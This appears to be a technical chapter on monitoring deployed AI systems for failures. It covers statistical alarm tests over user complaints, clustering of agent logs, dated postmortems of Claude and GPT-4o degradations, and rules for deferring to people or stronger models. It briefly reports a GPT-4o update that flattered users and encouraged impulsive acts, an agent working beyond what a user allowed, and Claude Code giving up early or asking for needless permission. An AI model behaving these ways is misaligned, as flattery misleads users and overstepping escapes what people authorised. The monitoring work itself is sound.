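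Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, describe tests that an operator can check after every report. They designed these to find demographic groups that a system harms disproportionately, but an input class can take the place of a demographic group. The tests look for groups in which

μ > β · μ₀

Here μ is the group's share of reports, μ₀ is its share of all users, and β is how much overrepresentation the operator will tolerate. If the marketplace tolerates a doubling, β is 2, and the limit for the partner's customers is 4 percent of reports.

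One of the tests works like a series of bets against the claim that the group's share is within this limit. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after every report, multiplies it by

1 + λ · (x − β · μ₀)

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. With λ at 1, a complaint about the partner's receipts multiplies the stake by 1.96, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.96. If the partner's true share is exactly 4 percent, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 1.96 + 0.96 × 0.96, or 1, so the bet is fair. If the share is lower, the bet loses on average.

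By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 10,000. The marketplace can therefore trigger an alarm for a class when its stake reaches 10,000. Across 500 classes, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 500/10,000, or 5 percent.

If the partner's customers keep sending six of the 45 complaints each day, the stake is multiplied daily by 1.96⁶ × 0.96³⁹, or about 11.5, and the alarm goes off on the fourth day. If the marketplace had watched only this class, the alarm level would have been 20 and the alarm would have gone off on the second day, so watching the 499 other classes delays the alarm by two days.

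The researchers' other test counts the group's reports and triggers an alarm when the count exceeds

t · β · μ₀ + ½ · √(2.07 · t · ln(N · (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

where t is the number of reports so far, N is the number of groups and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. The term with log₂ t raises the threshold slightly as reports accumulate, which pays for the repeated checks. In the refund example, this test would take 19 days. Replacing the ½ with a smaller number makes it much faster, but the guarantee then holds only approximately.

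Both tests assume that the operator knows each group's share of users. In their basic form, they also assume that the mix of reports stays the same from the start, which makes a sudden change harder to detect. After 100 ordinary days, a gambler who always bets with λ at 1 would have lost nearly everything, and the new receipts would take almost seven weeks to trigger an alarm. The published version limits such losses by adjusting λ after every report. The marketplace could also start a new test every week, but this would cause more false alarms.

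### Results on vaccines and mortgages

The researchers ran the tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. They divided patients into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. Later studies had shown that young men were most at risk.

They also simulated complaints from about 183,000 people denied mortgages by three large US lenders, to find which of 115 groups the lenders denied unusually often despite healthy finances. The mortgage columns show the number of reports before the first alarm, averaged over 100 random orderings and assuming that everyone denied a loan reported it.

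| Test | Men aged 18–29, vaccine | Boys aged 12–17, vaccine | Mortgages, β = 1.2 | Mortgages, β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 61 reports (Mar 23) | 241 (May 8) | 519 | 9,977 |
| Counting, exact guarantee | 69 (Mar 28) | 530 (May 30) | 1,546 | 29,751 (76 orderings) |
| Counting, approximate guarantee | 34 (Feb 22) | 256 (May 10) | 69 | 2,703 |

The approximate test was fastest on mortgages, but it tended to pick out groups that had suffered less harm. The betting test seems the better compromise. It needed 19 times as many reports when β was raised from 1.2 to 1.8, so an operator should start with a low β. The guarantees allow the operator to retest the same reports with higher values.

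The vaccine dates make the test look faster than it would have been in practice, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. The researchers suggest that early case reports could have prompted the search. Without such reports, staff would have had to test many side effects in every group, though adding groups delays these tests only slightly.

### What a billion users write

The five steps depend on staff being able to separate fault reports from other messages. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, studied all 50.4 million feedback messages that six services of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment platform, received in one year. The feedback forms were meant for reporting problems, but many users asked questions, suggested features such as a yawning emoji, or wrote about their lives.

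The researchers trained a classifier to recognise messages that report a fault. It labelled 67 percent of messages about the main chat service as fault reports, but only 11 percent of those about the workplace version and about 34 percent across all six services. When the researchers read 10,000 randomly chosen messages themselves, they found that 55.5 percent reported a fault. The classifier's measured error rates explain only about 4 percentage points of this difference, so it is uncertain whether most of the feedback was irrelevant, though a large part clearly was.

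Users of the main chat service must choose a category, step by step, before they can write anything. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this discourages irrelevant messages. It may also discourage people with a real problem, but the researchers didn't measure how many users gave up.

In a test on messages that people had labelled, the classifier missed 14 percent of fault reports. If it missed the same share in every group, the comparison between groups would hardly change. But it could miss more reports of a new kind of failure, because it learned from past ones. The researchers found that the topics of fault reports stayed much the same from one software version to the next, which supports training a filter on old messages. But a new problem in 2 percent of messages would barely change the overall distribution of topics, so this result doesn't rule out new kinds of failure, which matter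 most here.

Jiang and colleagues also examined 509 confirmed problems that users had reported, each rated from level 1 (most severe) to level 5. Severe problems generally drew more reports, but one level-2 problem drew only 15, while a level-5 problem drew 10,500. An operator that always investigated the largest group of reports first would probably have reached the level-2 problem very late. The study left out problems that no user reported, so it doesn't measure how many severe ones users missed.

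The wording of single messages was little help in finding severe problems, since negative or long messages were generally no more likely to describe one. The researchers recommend combining feedback with automatic monitors. Comparing each group with its expected rate would also help a little, since 15 reports might be many for a rarely used function.

### Uneven reporting, delay and publicity

The number of complaints depends on how often a system fails and on how readily people complain. Dai, Gradu and colleagues separate the two:

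μ / μ₀ = relative risk × relative willingness to report

Relative risk is a group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, and relative willingness is its number of reports per harmful event divided by the average number. If no group's relative willingness exceeds b, a group that passes the test has a relative risk of at least β/b.

The partner's customers send 6 of 45 complaints, or 13.3 percent, which is 6.7 times their share of requests. If they complain at most 1.5 times as readily as other customers, the assistant fails them at least 4.4 times as often as average. In fact, the assistant gets 40 percent of their decisions wrong, almost 11 times the overall rate of 3.7 percent, so they seem to complain less readily than average.

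The formula accounts for groups that complain a lot but not for groups that rarely complain. If only one in 80 customers complained about a wrong refusal, the new receipts would add one complaint a day, and nobody would notice. Dai and colleagues cite studies in which different groups reported different problems at different rates. People may not know they can report a problem, or may find it too much trouble. A report button next to each refusal would help, and staff could check a random sample of decisions affecting groups that rarely complain.

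Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow three corrections from agencies that track diseases.

The first correction is for delay. The marketplace normally gets 40 complaints for 300 wrong decisions, so 80 wrong decisions should produce about 11. Only six arrived on the first day, but the other five customers may not have written yet. If past records show that 55 percent of complaints arrive on the day of the decision, the six received that day imply a total of about 11 (6/0.55). Epidemiologists call this kind of estimate nowcasting.

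The number of requests also matters, because a shop with more of them will attract more complaints even if the assistant's error rate stays the same. If a sale doubled the partner's share of requests to 4 percent, the expected number of complaints would rise to 1.6 a day. The chance of six or more in a day would then be about 0.006, roughly 30 times as high as before.

The last correction is for publicity, since people report more when a problem is in the news. For incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, Abraham and colleagues fitted a model of the form

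log(expected reports) = log(exposure) + a + b · (media attention)

They estimated exposure from the popularity of eight open-source tools and estimated attention from Google searches for "deepfake". More reports than expected from these estimates suggest a real increase. For the marketplace, comparing shares of complaints already corrects for general news about the assistant, which should increase complaints from every shop, but not for a news story only about the partner's customers.

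To see how much incident reports reveal, researchers compared news-based records of self-driving car incidents with the collision reports that California requires companies to file within ten days. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for a delay barely improved it. The researchers also used each source to sort the months into six phases, such as rare or rapidly expanding. The phases matched in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

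The researchers conclude that experts have to interpret such records using their knowledge of how people use the technology. A service with 40 complaints a day has more reports to work with than the news-based database, which had only 75 self-driving incidents from more than ten years, but no correction can recover a failure that nobody reported.

### Clustering agent logs when nobody complains

Some failures don't bother anyone enough to prompt a complaint. For example, an agent may get a wrong result from a tool, try another method and finish the task anyway. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that the company Rival built to find such problems in agents' logs.

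Taxi splits each run into steps, which include messages, tool calls and their results, and clusters the steps by similarity. A language model names each cluster from a few examples, and new steps join the nearest cluster. Because the language model processes only a small sample, the method takes little enough compute to cover millions of steps. Engineers can also define clusters by text patterns, such as a recurring error message.

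Dar describes five problems that users of the system found in production:

| What the steps had in common | What was wrong | Why it had gone unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that found nothing | A tool silently treated valid search patterns as having no match | Agents tried other methods and often finished |
| Work outside the assigned task | The agent investigated more than the user had allowed | The runs still counted as completed |
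| Repeated lookups of the same fact | Agents rediscovered unchanging information on every run | No run failed, and each lookup cost little |
| A missing tool, several retries, then giving up | Nobody had installed a tool that the agent expected | Each run looked like a separate mistake |
| Failed logins to one service | Someone had revoked a shared credential | The failures seemed unrelated |

These are the company's own anecdotes. Dar doesn't report how many clusters people inspected without finding a problem, or how many known faults the clusters missed. The cases do show that failures can be easy to recognise when runs are viewed together, even when each run looks acceptable by itself.

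Staff might discover the new receipts this way from the refund assistant's logs. One cluster could contain steps in which the assistant concludes that a purchase is years too old. If that cluster normally gained five steps a day and then gained 80 in one day, staff would have a reason to read some of them. This could work even if the assistant were completely confident and no customer complained, provided the log included the assistant's reasoning.

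A public benchmark provides some firmer evidence that clusters can separate reliable from unreliable work. Four agents judged whether 2,737 warnings about code were real security flaws. Dar left out one repository with doubtful labels and grouped the runs by the subject of the step in which the agent gave its verdict. The agents were right about a quarter of the time on website front ends and on network security, and almost 90 percent of the time on outside or non-production code. Dar needed the benchmark's answer key to identify the unreliable clusters, so an operator without one would have to check a sample from each cluster.

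Old clusters can also hide new behaviour, as Dar acknowledges. The basic method puts every step in the nearest cluster, even a step that resembles nothing in the logs. To find unfamiliar inputs, an operator should read the steps farthest from their cluster's centre and rebuild the clusters periodically.

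## What user complaints caught, and how long it took

Anthropic and OpenAI have published dated accounts of several cases where users noticed that an AI product had got worse while the company's own tests looked normal. The causes were faults in the servers that run a model, changes to product settings and a model update, rather than unfamiliar inputs; users were sending the same kinds of requests as before. The cases are still useful evidence of how well complaints detect failures, because the companies later worked out when most of the faults began.

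### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. The first began on August 5, when about 0.8 percent of requests to its Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing to handle a million tokens of text at once. Those requests got worse answers.

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their reports from the usual variation in feedback. If, for example, Sonnet 4 normally drew 1,000 complaints a day, and a misrouted request was five times as likely as any other to cause one, complaints would have risen by 32 a day, which is about one standard deviation.

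Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. A wrong setting on some servers gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense, so a question in English could get an answer with Thai characters in the middle. New code for choosing tokens exposed a bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token.

On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the misrouting much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, misrouting affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. With the same invented numbers, that would mean 640 extra complaints a day, or 20 standard deviations. Negative reports spiked on August 29, but staff didn't immediately connect them with the change. By late August, the number and persistence of the complaints had led the company to open an investigation.

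Engineers removed the faulty setting on September 2. On September 4 they released a fix for the misrouting and withdrew the new token code from Haiku 3.5, a smaller model. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's public status page, listed two faults as resolved on September 9. Three days later it added Opus 3, an older model, to the list of those affected by the second fault. Users had kept reporting problems with Opus 3, which showed that the first repair was incomplete.

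About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the misrouting had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A low error rate per request can affect many users. If 0.8 percent of messages are misrouted independently, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual errors clustered, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some people therefore got many bad answers in a row while others got none, and their reports contradicted each other.

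#### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks on a change, has engineers try it, and releases it to a small group first. The company says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Noise makes a fault that affects so few requests hard to detect. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of test questions correctly, and misrouting lowers that by 20 points on 0.8 percent of them. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.16 points. A test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would need nearly 400,000 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. A test that bypasses the live routing system would never detect the drop, however many questions it used. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

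The token bug was hard to study even after engineers suspected it, because it appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests a server handled together, which calculations ran before and after it, and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they withdrew the new code there as a precaution.

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers could examine the conversation behind a complaint sent through the feedback button, but usually not the one behind a social media post saying that Claude had got worse.

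### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a later wave of complaints to three changes in its coding products; the models had not changed.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. It did so because some users had waited so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7. Its tests had already shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits at medium effort, but the company misjudged which of these its users cared about more.

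The second change, on March 26, was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again at every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained that the agent was forgetful and repetitive. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too soon. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because the deletions prevented its servers from reusing stored work.

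This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One experiment suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

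On April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and to 100 words in most final answers. Weeks of internal testing had revealed no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

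A drop on one evaluation out of many is modest evidence, since at least one will usually show a drop by chance. On a test of 500 questions with 80 percent accuracy, two independent runs typically differ by about 2.5 points. Two models showed a similar drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing the line took little effort.

#### What users measured for themselves

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, said in *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that she based this on 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She claimed that Claude had shifted from reading files before acting to editing them first.

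Her team also automatically checked for times when the agent gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for permission it didn't need. TechRadar reports that, by her count, these rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. Claw Times, citing The Register, dates the change to March 8 and adds that the average number of file reads before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.

The March date fits the lower effort setting, which Anthropic had introduced four days earlier. But Laurenzo placed the start of the decline in February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that one February change only hid the model's reasoning from the screen, without affecting it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the symptoms she reported closely match the three causes, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim. Her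 data also come from one team, whose work may have changed over the same months. Counting file reads is still a useful way to monitor an agent, because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Other outside measurements are harder to interpret. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in code quality, on a measure that combined defects, security problems and completed tasks. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52 percent of its test tasks, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.1 and 50 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Differences of one or two points from older models are hardly evidence of a decline, though Nolan presents the Veracode result as a sign of one.

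According to Nolan, Anthropic first responded publicly that it had made changes to reduce waiting and in response to feedback, and had announced them in its list of updates. Its full explanation came 50 days after the first change. Some initial doubt about the complaints was reasonable, because people often complain that a model has declined. Users said the same of GPT-4 in 2023, when OpenAI denied having significantly changed its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. But several users told Anthropic that they felt dismissed, and people who expect to be dismissed have less reason to report problems.

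### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in five days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

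The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

User feedback probably helped cause the fault as well as reveal it. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI suspects this weakened the influence of the reward that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment would tend to do well on it. An operator that collects only quick ratings could easily mistake this kind of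 failure for an improvement.

### Comparing the delays

The table also includes a fault in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that affected a small group of users. A blank cell means that the companies and users have not given that date or share.

| Fault | Start | First reports | Investigation | Cause found | Fix (days after start) | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | Aug 5, 2025 | Early Aug | Late Aug | | Sep 4 (30) | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first; 16% in the worst hour |
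| Claude: nonsensical tokens | Aug 25, 2025 | | Late Aug | By Sep 2 | Sep 2 (8) | |
| Claude: missing likely tokens | Aug 25 or 26, 2025 | | Late Aug | | Haiku 3.5: Sep 4 (9 or 10); Opus 3: Sep 12 (17 or 18) | |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Mar 4, 2026 | Soon after | Early Mar | | Apr 7 (34) | |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Mar 26, 2026 | | Already under way | Over a week to find | Apr 10 (15) | |
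| Claude Code: length limits | Apr 16, 2026 | | Already under way | By Apr 20 | Apr 20 (4) | |
| ChatGPT: sycophancy | Apr 24, 2025 | By Apr 27 | Apr 25–27 | Early assessment by May 2 | Prompt: Apr 27 (3); old version: about Apr 29 (5) | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT after release |
| Codex: slow libraries | Oct 1, 2025 | | General inquiry in Oct missed it | Jan 8, 2026 | Jan 9 (100) | |

The fix dates mark when engineers released or merged a repair, and the full rollout could take longer. The misrouting fix, for example, didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platform until September 16.

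Only some of these delays measure how quickly complaints reveal a fault. Anthropic found the length-limit problem within four days because complaints about other faults had already started an investigation. It knew all along that it had lowered the effort setting, but took 34 days to restore it, and spent most of that time deciding whether the users were right.

The sycophantic update was probably quick to detect because it reached everyone within two days and had a similar effect in many conversations. It was also quick to undo, because OpenAI could restore the old version before it understood the cause. The misrouting, by contrast, affected few requests and had no distinctive symptom, and it lasted more than three weeks before the change on August 29 made it conspicuous.

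### What overlapping faults do to groups of complaints

Overlapping faults make a problem easier to notice but harder to diagnose. Anthropic says its 2026 changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

Suppose a service normally gets 100 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and three faults add 30, 20 and 10 more. The total of 160 is six standard deviations above normal and sets off an alarm. If engineers first fix the fault that caused 20 complaints, the total falls to 140, which is still four standard deviations too high, so they might conclude that the repair failed. If they fix the smallest fault first, the total falls only to 150, a drop too small to distinguish from daily variation.

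Grouping complaints by their wording may not help, because users could naturally describe all three faults as "Claude got worse", and the one bug that deleted reasoning produced complaints about both forgetfulness and usage limits. Grouping them by features the system records, such as the model, software version or server, is more promising. If sessions that had been idle for an hour normally account for 5 of the 100 daily complaints, and the smallest fault adds 10 more to that group, the chance of seeing 15 or more in a day without a fault is about 0.0002. This works only if someone records idle time and thinks to group complaints by it.

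In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team changed its feedback system to link each complaint to the exact hardware that had handled the conversation, and it was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, says the team started investigating because public complaints were rising, even though its main product figures looked normal.

The team found several small faults but no single large one. One was a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer, which affected under 0.25 percent of sessions. The team also checked whether user return rates varied with hardware, software version and other features of the requests. This analysis and separate tests both pointed to slightly worse results on some older machines, and the team removed those machines. This kind of analysis can detect dissatisfied users who leave without complaining.

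### A quiet failure in a small group

The same investigation missed a serious fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside user, johnzfitch, describes how a security measure released on October 1, 2025, removed certain settings whenever Codex ran another program. Some users' programs needed those settings to find fast mathematical software or use a graphics processor. Without them, the programs often ran on slower software and gave no error message. In one of his tests, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24.

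The slowdown affected only people with certain software setups, mostly in scientific and other heavy computing. Their settings were correct in their own terminals but missing inside Codex. They noticed that Codex felt slow, but other users often complained of that too. Tibo reports that the team checked complaints about speed against its own records, found that response times had improved, and turned to other explanations. The team also ran evaluations on every version from 0.40 onward, including the faulty one, without finding the cause. The evaluations probably didn't use the kinds of setup that triggered the slowdown.

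The user traced the fault and reported it with a test on January 8, 2026. OpenAI merged a repair the next day. Much of this account comes from him, including a claim that some graphics work ran 100 to 300 times slower. But OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold in its release notes and thanked him for the investigation. OpenAI cited an earlier user report of the same problem in the message with its fix, so that first report had not been enough to get the problem fixed.

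This was a fault in the software around the model, not an error in the model's answers. A failure on unfamiliar inputs could go unreported just as easily if it affected few people, looked like an ordinary annoyance and left the work apparently complete. This is more likely when the model's use is automated. A user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with Claude Code can see and correct a drop in quality, while an automated process may carry the error through several later tasks before anyone notices.

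### Estimating how many failures complaints miss

All these cases became public because somebody eventually complained loudly or precisely enough. They can't show what share of failures complaints catch, because they exclude failures that nobody reported.

Users rarely rate replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks and found that they rated only about 0.6 percent of its replies, in 2 percent of conversations. At that rate, a group with 50 conversations a week would produce about one rated conversation a week, and the rating might be positive.

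Operators can also look for dissatisfaction in what users write during a conversation, such as a request to redo the work. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of it in 13,582 of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn, or about 9 percent. Such signs are far more common than ratings, but they include complaints about style and complaints based on unrealistic expectations. The count also leaves out people who gave up after one bad answer.

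A method from city government estimates silence from repeated reports. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses duplicate reports of the same pothole or fallen tree to estimate how quickly residents report one. If independent reports arrive at an average rate of λ a day, the chance that a problem lasting d days draws none is

e^(−λd)

Suppose known faults affecting small shops draw 0.2 complaints a day from the marketplace's customers. A similar fault that lasts ten days has a 14 percent chance of drawing none. The method needs different people to encounter the same problem and report it independently. A single wrong refusal affects only one customer, so the marketplace would have to treat the whole faulty class as one incident. The reports would also stop being independent once customers began reading each other's complaints online, as Claude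 Code's users did.

Checking decisions at random would give more direct evidence. Staff would look for errors whether or not anyone had complained, then count how many had led to a complaint. An ordinary random sample would contain few cases from small classes, so the marketplace should check a fixed number from each class. Twenty decisions from each of 500 classes would be 10,000 checks, or about 110 a day over three months.

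The marketplace could then compare the faults that each method found. If complaints revealed 20 faulty classes, the random checks revealed 15, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The two methods together found 25, which leaves about five that neither caught. This estimate assumes that the two methods find faults independently. Severe faults are easier to find with either method, so the true number missed would probably be higher.

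## Routing affected inputs to another model, a rule or a person

Once staff know that the refund assistant mishandles some requests, another model, a rule or a person has to handle those requests until engineers fix the assistant. The marketplace can escalate individual requests when the assistant's confidence is low. It can also reroute a whole class of inputs, such as every receipt in the partner's new layout, regardless of confidence.

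The table compares these choices for the 200 new receipts that arrive each day. The assistant gets 80 of them wrong, including 36 of the 60 it has low confidence in. The staff get 5 percent of their decisions wrong.

| Sent to staff | Coverage | Assistant's errors | Error rate among receipts it keeps | Staff errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80 | 40% | 0 | 80 |
| The 60 with low confidence | 70% | 44 | 31% | 3 | 47 |
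| All 200 | 0% | 0 | | 10 | 10 |

Lower coverage usually means a lower error rate on the inputs the model still answers, but the size of the drop depends on the inputs. On ordinary requests, the error rate was only 0.7 percent at 70 percent coverage.

If the assistant had high confidence in all 80 errors, escalating its 60 least certain decisions would catch none of them and add about three more, because the staff would get about three of those 60 correct decisions wrong. The marketplace would instead have to route the whole class to the staff. They would review 120 receipts a day that the assistant would have decided correctly, but at $2 a review and $30 an error, the 200 reviews would cost $400 and prevent $2,100 in errors.

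### Chow's reject rule

The theory of escalating single inputs goes back to Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, who worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to decide. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a rejection cost c. If the most likely answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the system should

reject if p ≤ 1 − c

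For the marketplace, c is 2/30, or about 0.067, so it should escalate any decision with a confidence of 0.933 or less. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule reaches the same error rate with fewer escalations.

The cost can also vary between inputs, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A wrong decision might cost $6 for a mug and $200 for a sofa. If a review still costs $2, the marketplace should escalate the mug at a confidence of 0.67 or less and the sofa at 0.99 or less.

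*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best strategy for operators who can't quantify the harm of an error but can set a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage.

All of these rules assume that the fallback is equally good at everything, since a rejection costs the same whoever handles it next.

### Learning to defer

People are better at some inputs than others, and they may have information that the model lacks. A refund clerk can phone the partner shop, for example. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore compare the model with the person on each input. If only errors matter, the best policy is to

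defer if (chance the model is right) ≤ (chance the person is right)

The system should send an input to a person when the person's chance of getting it right is higher than the model's confidence. An input that the person almost never gets wrong should therefore go to the person even if the model is 90 percent confident. If the person would be right only half the time, the system should use the model's answer, even at 70 percent confidence.

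Mozannar and Sontag train a single network both to answer and to decide when to defer. They add "defer" to its list of possible answers and train it to reduce

loss = −log P(right answer) − e · log P(defer)

where e is 1 if the person got that training example right and 0 if not. When the person was wrong, only the right answer lowers the loss. When the person was right, deferring lowers it too. A small network can then concentrate on the inputs that people find hard. The method needs past inputs for which the operator has both the right answer and the person's decision.

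The test used small pictures of ten kinds of object and a simulated expert who was perfect on some kinds and guessed on the rest. The method beat a comparison of two separately trained confidence scores, one for the classifier and one for the expert, by 1 percentage point on average. It also beat, by 1.9 points, a program that learned only to recognise the expert's good kinds and defer on all of them. That program, which resembles a class-level route, deferred even on pictures that the classifier could have handled well.

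In a more realistic test, they simulated the expert with labels from real people, which were right 95.2 percent of the time. Their method reached 96.3 percent accuracy overall, with the classifier keeping 52 percent of the pictures. Using the two separate scores, overall accuracy was 95.1 percent and the classifier kept 79 percent. Part of their method's higher accuracy therefore came from sending more pictures to the expert.

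Combining a model with a person can also make results worse for one group. Mozannar and Sontag simulated reviewers who were equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The rate at which acceptable tweets were flagged differed between the two groups by 0.03 for the reviewers alone and 0.23 for the classifier alone, but by 0.45 when separate confidence scores decided who judged each tweet. After adding a fallback, an operator should check error rates for each input class, even if the overall rate has improved.

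*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) recounts how later researchers extended learning-to-defer methods to cover several experts. None of these methods helps on the first day the new receipts arrive, because the marketplace has no record of how well the assistant or its staff handle them.

### When a stronger model is worth its cost

A larger model is usually cheaper than a person, and the operator can compare it with the main model in the same way:

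escalate if (p₂ − p₁) × (value of a correct answer) > extra cost

Here p₁ is the main model's chance of being right on an input and p₂ is the fallback's. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule is the best possible when the fallback model costs a fixed amount to run.

On the new receipts, the assistant is right 60 percent of the time. A model that is right 85 percent of the time has a headroom of 25 percentage points and would make 50 more correct decisions a day. If each extra correct decision is worth $30, the gain is $7.50 per receipt, far more than most model calls cost. A model that is right 61 percent of the time would make only two more correct decisions a day, a gain of 30 cents per receipt. The same calculation works for choosing between two fallbacks. Staff who are right 95 percent of the time add 10 points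 over the 85 percent model, worth $3 per receipt, so they are the better choice if they cost less than $3 more per receipt than the model.

Confidence in the first model's answer doesn't directly measure p₂. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that escalating by confidence alone is still optimal if the second model is equally accurate on every input. This method can fail badly when the second model is a specialist. Suppose the assistant is right on 50 percent of handwritten receipts and 60 percent of the new printed ones, while a receipt-reading program is right on 40 and 85 percent. A confidence threshold would send the handwritten receipts first, even though the program is worse than the assistant at reading them. It would also send inputs that nobody can get right, such as a photograph too blurred to read.

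Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, writes the rule as a threshold on the first model's chance of being right:

escalate if p₁ < p₂ − (cost of escalation) / (cost of an error)

For staff who are right 95 percent of the time, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.067, or about 0.88. Chow's rule gave 0.93 because it does not account for the staff's own mistakes.

The marketplace can also apply this formula to a whole class of inputs. The assistant's average confidence on the new receipts might be 0.95, above the threshold, but staff have measured its accuracy on them at 0.60, far below it. When a random sample contradicts the confidence scores, the operator should use the measured accuracy in the formula. Shaikh likewise names confident errors as the main way escalation fails.

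#### Estimating the gain without correct answers

Measuring p₁ and p₂ requires correct answers, which may be slow or expensive to obtain. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, estimate the gain from the models' outputs instead:

score = P(strong model disagrees with the weak answer) − P(strong model disagrees with itself)

Suppose the assistant refuses a refund and the stronger model, run many times on the same request, approves it 90 percent of the time. The stronger model therefore disagrees with the assistant 90 percent of the time, while two of its own answers differ 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The score is the difference between these rates, 0.72, so escalation looks worthwhile. If the stronger model approves the refund only half the time, both rates are 50 percent and the score is 0.

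Running the stronger model on every request would defeat the purpose of escalation, so Noorani and colleagues use earlier outputs from both models to train a predictor of the score. On three benchmarks, they also estimated the score directly by heavy sampling. Using this estimate to choose which questions to escalate worked better than using a perfect measure of the weak model's accuracy, as long as at most 40 percent of questions could go to the stronger model. Using the perfect measure did worse because it also meant escalating questions that both models got wrong.

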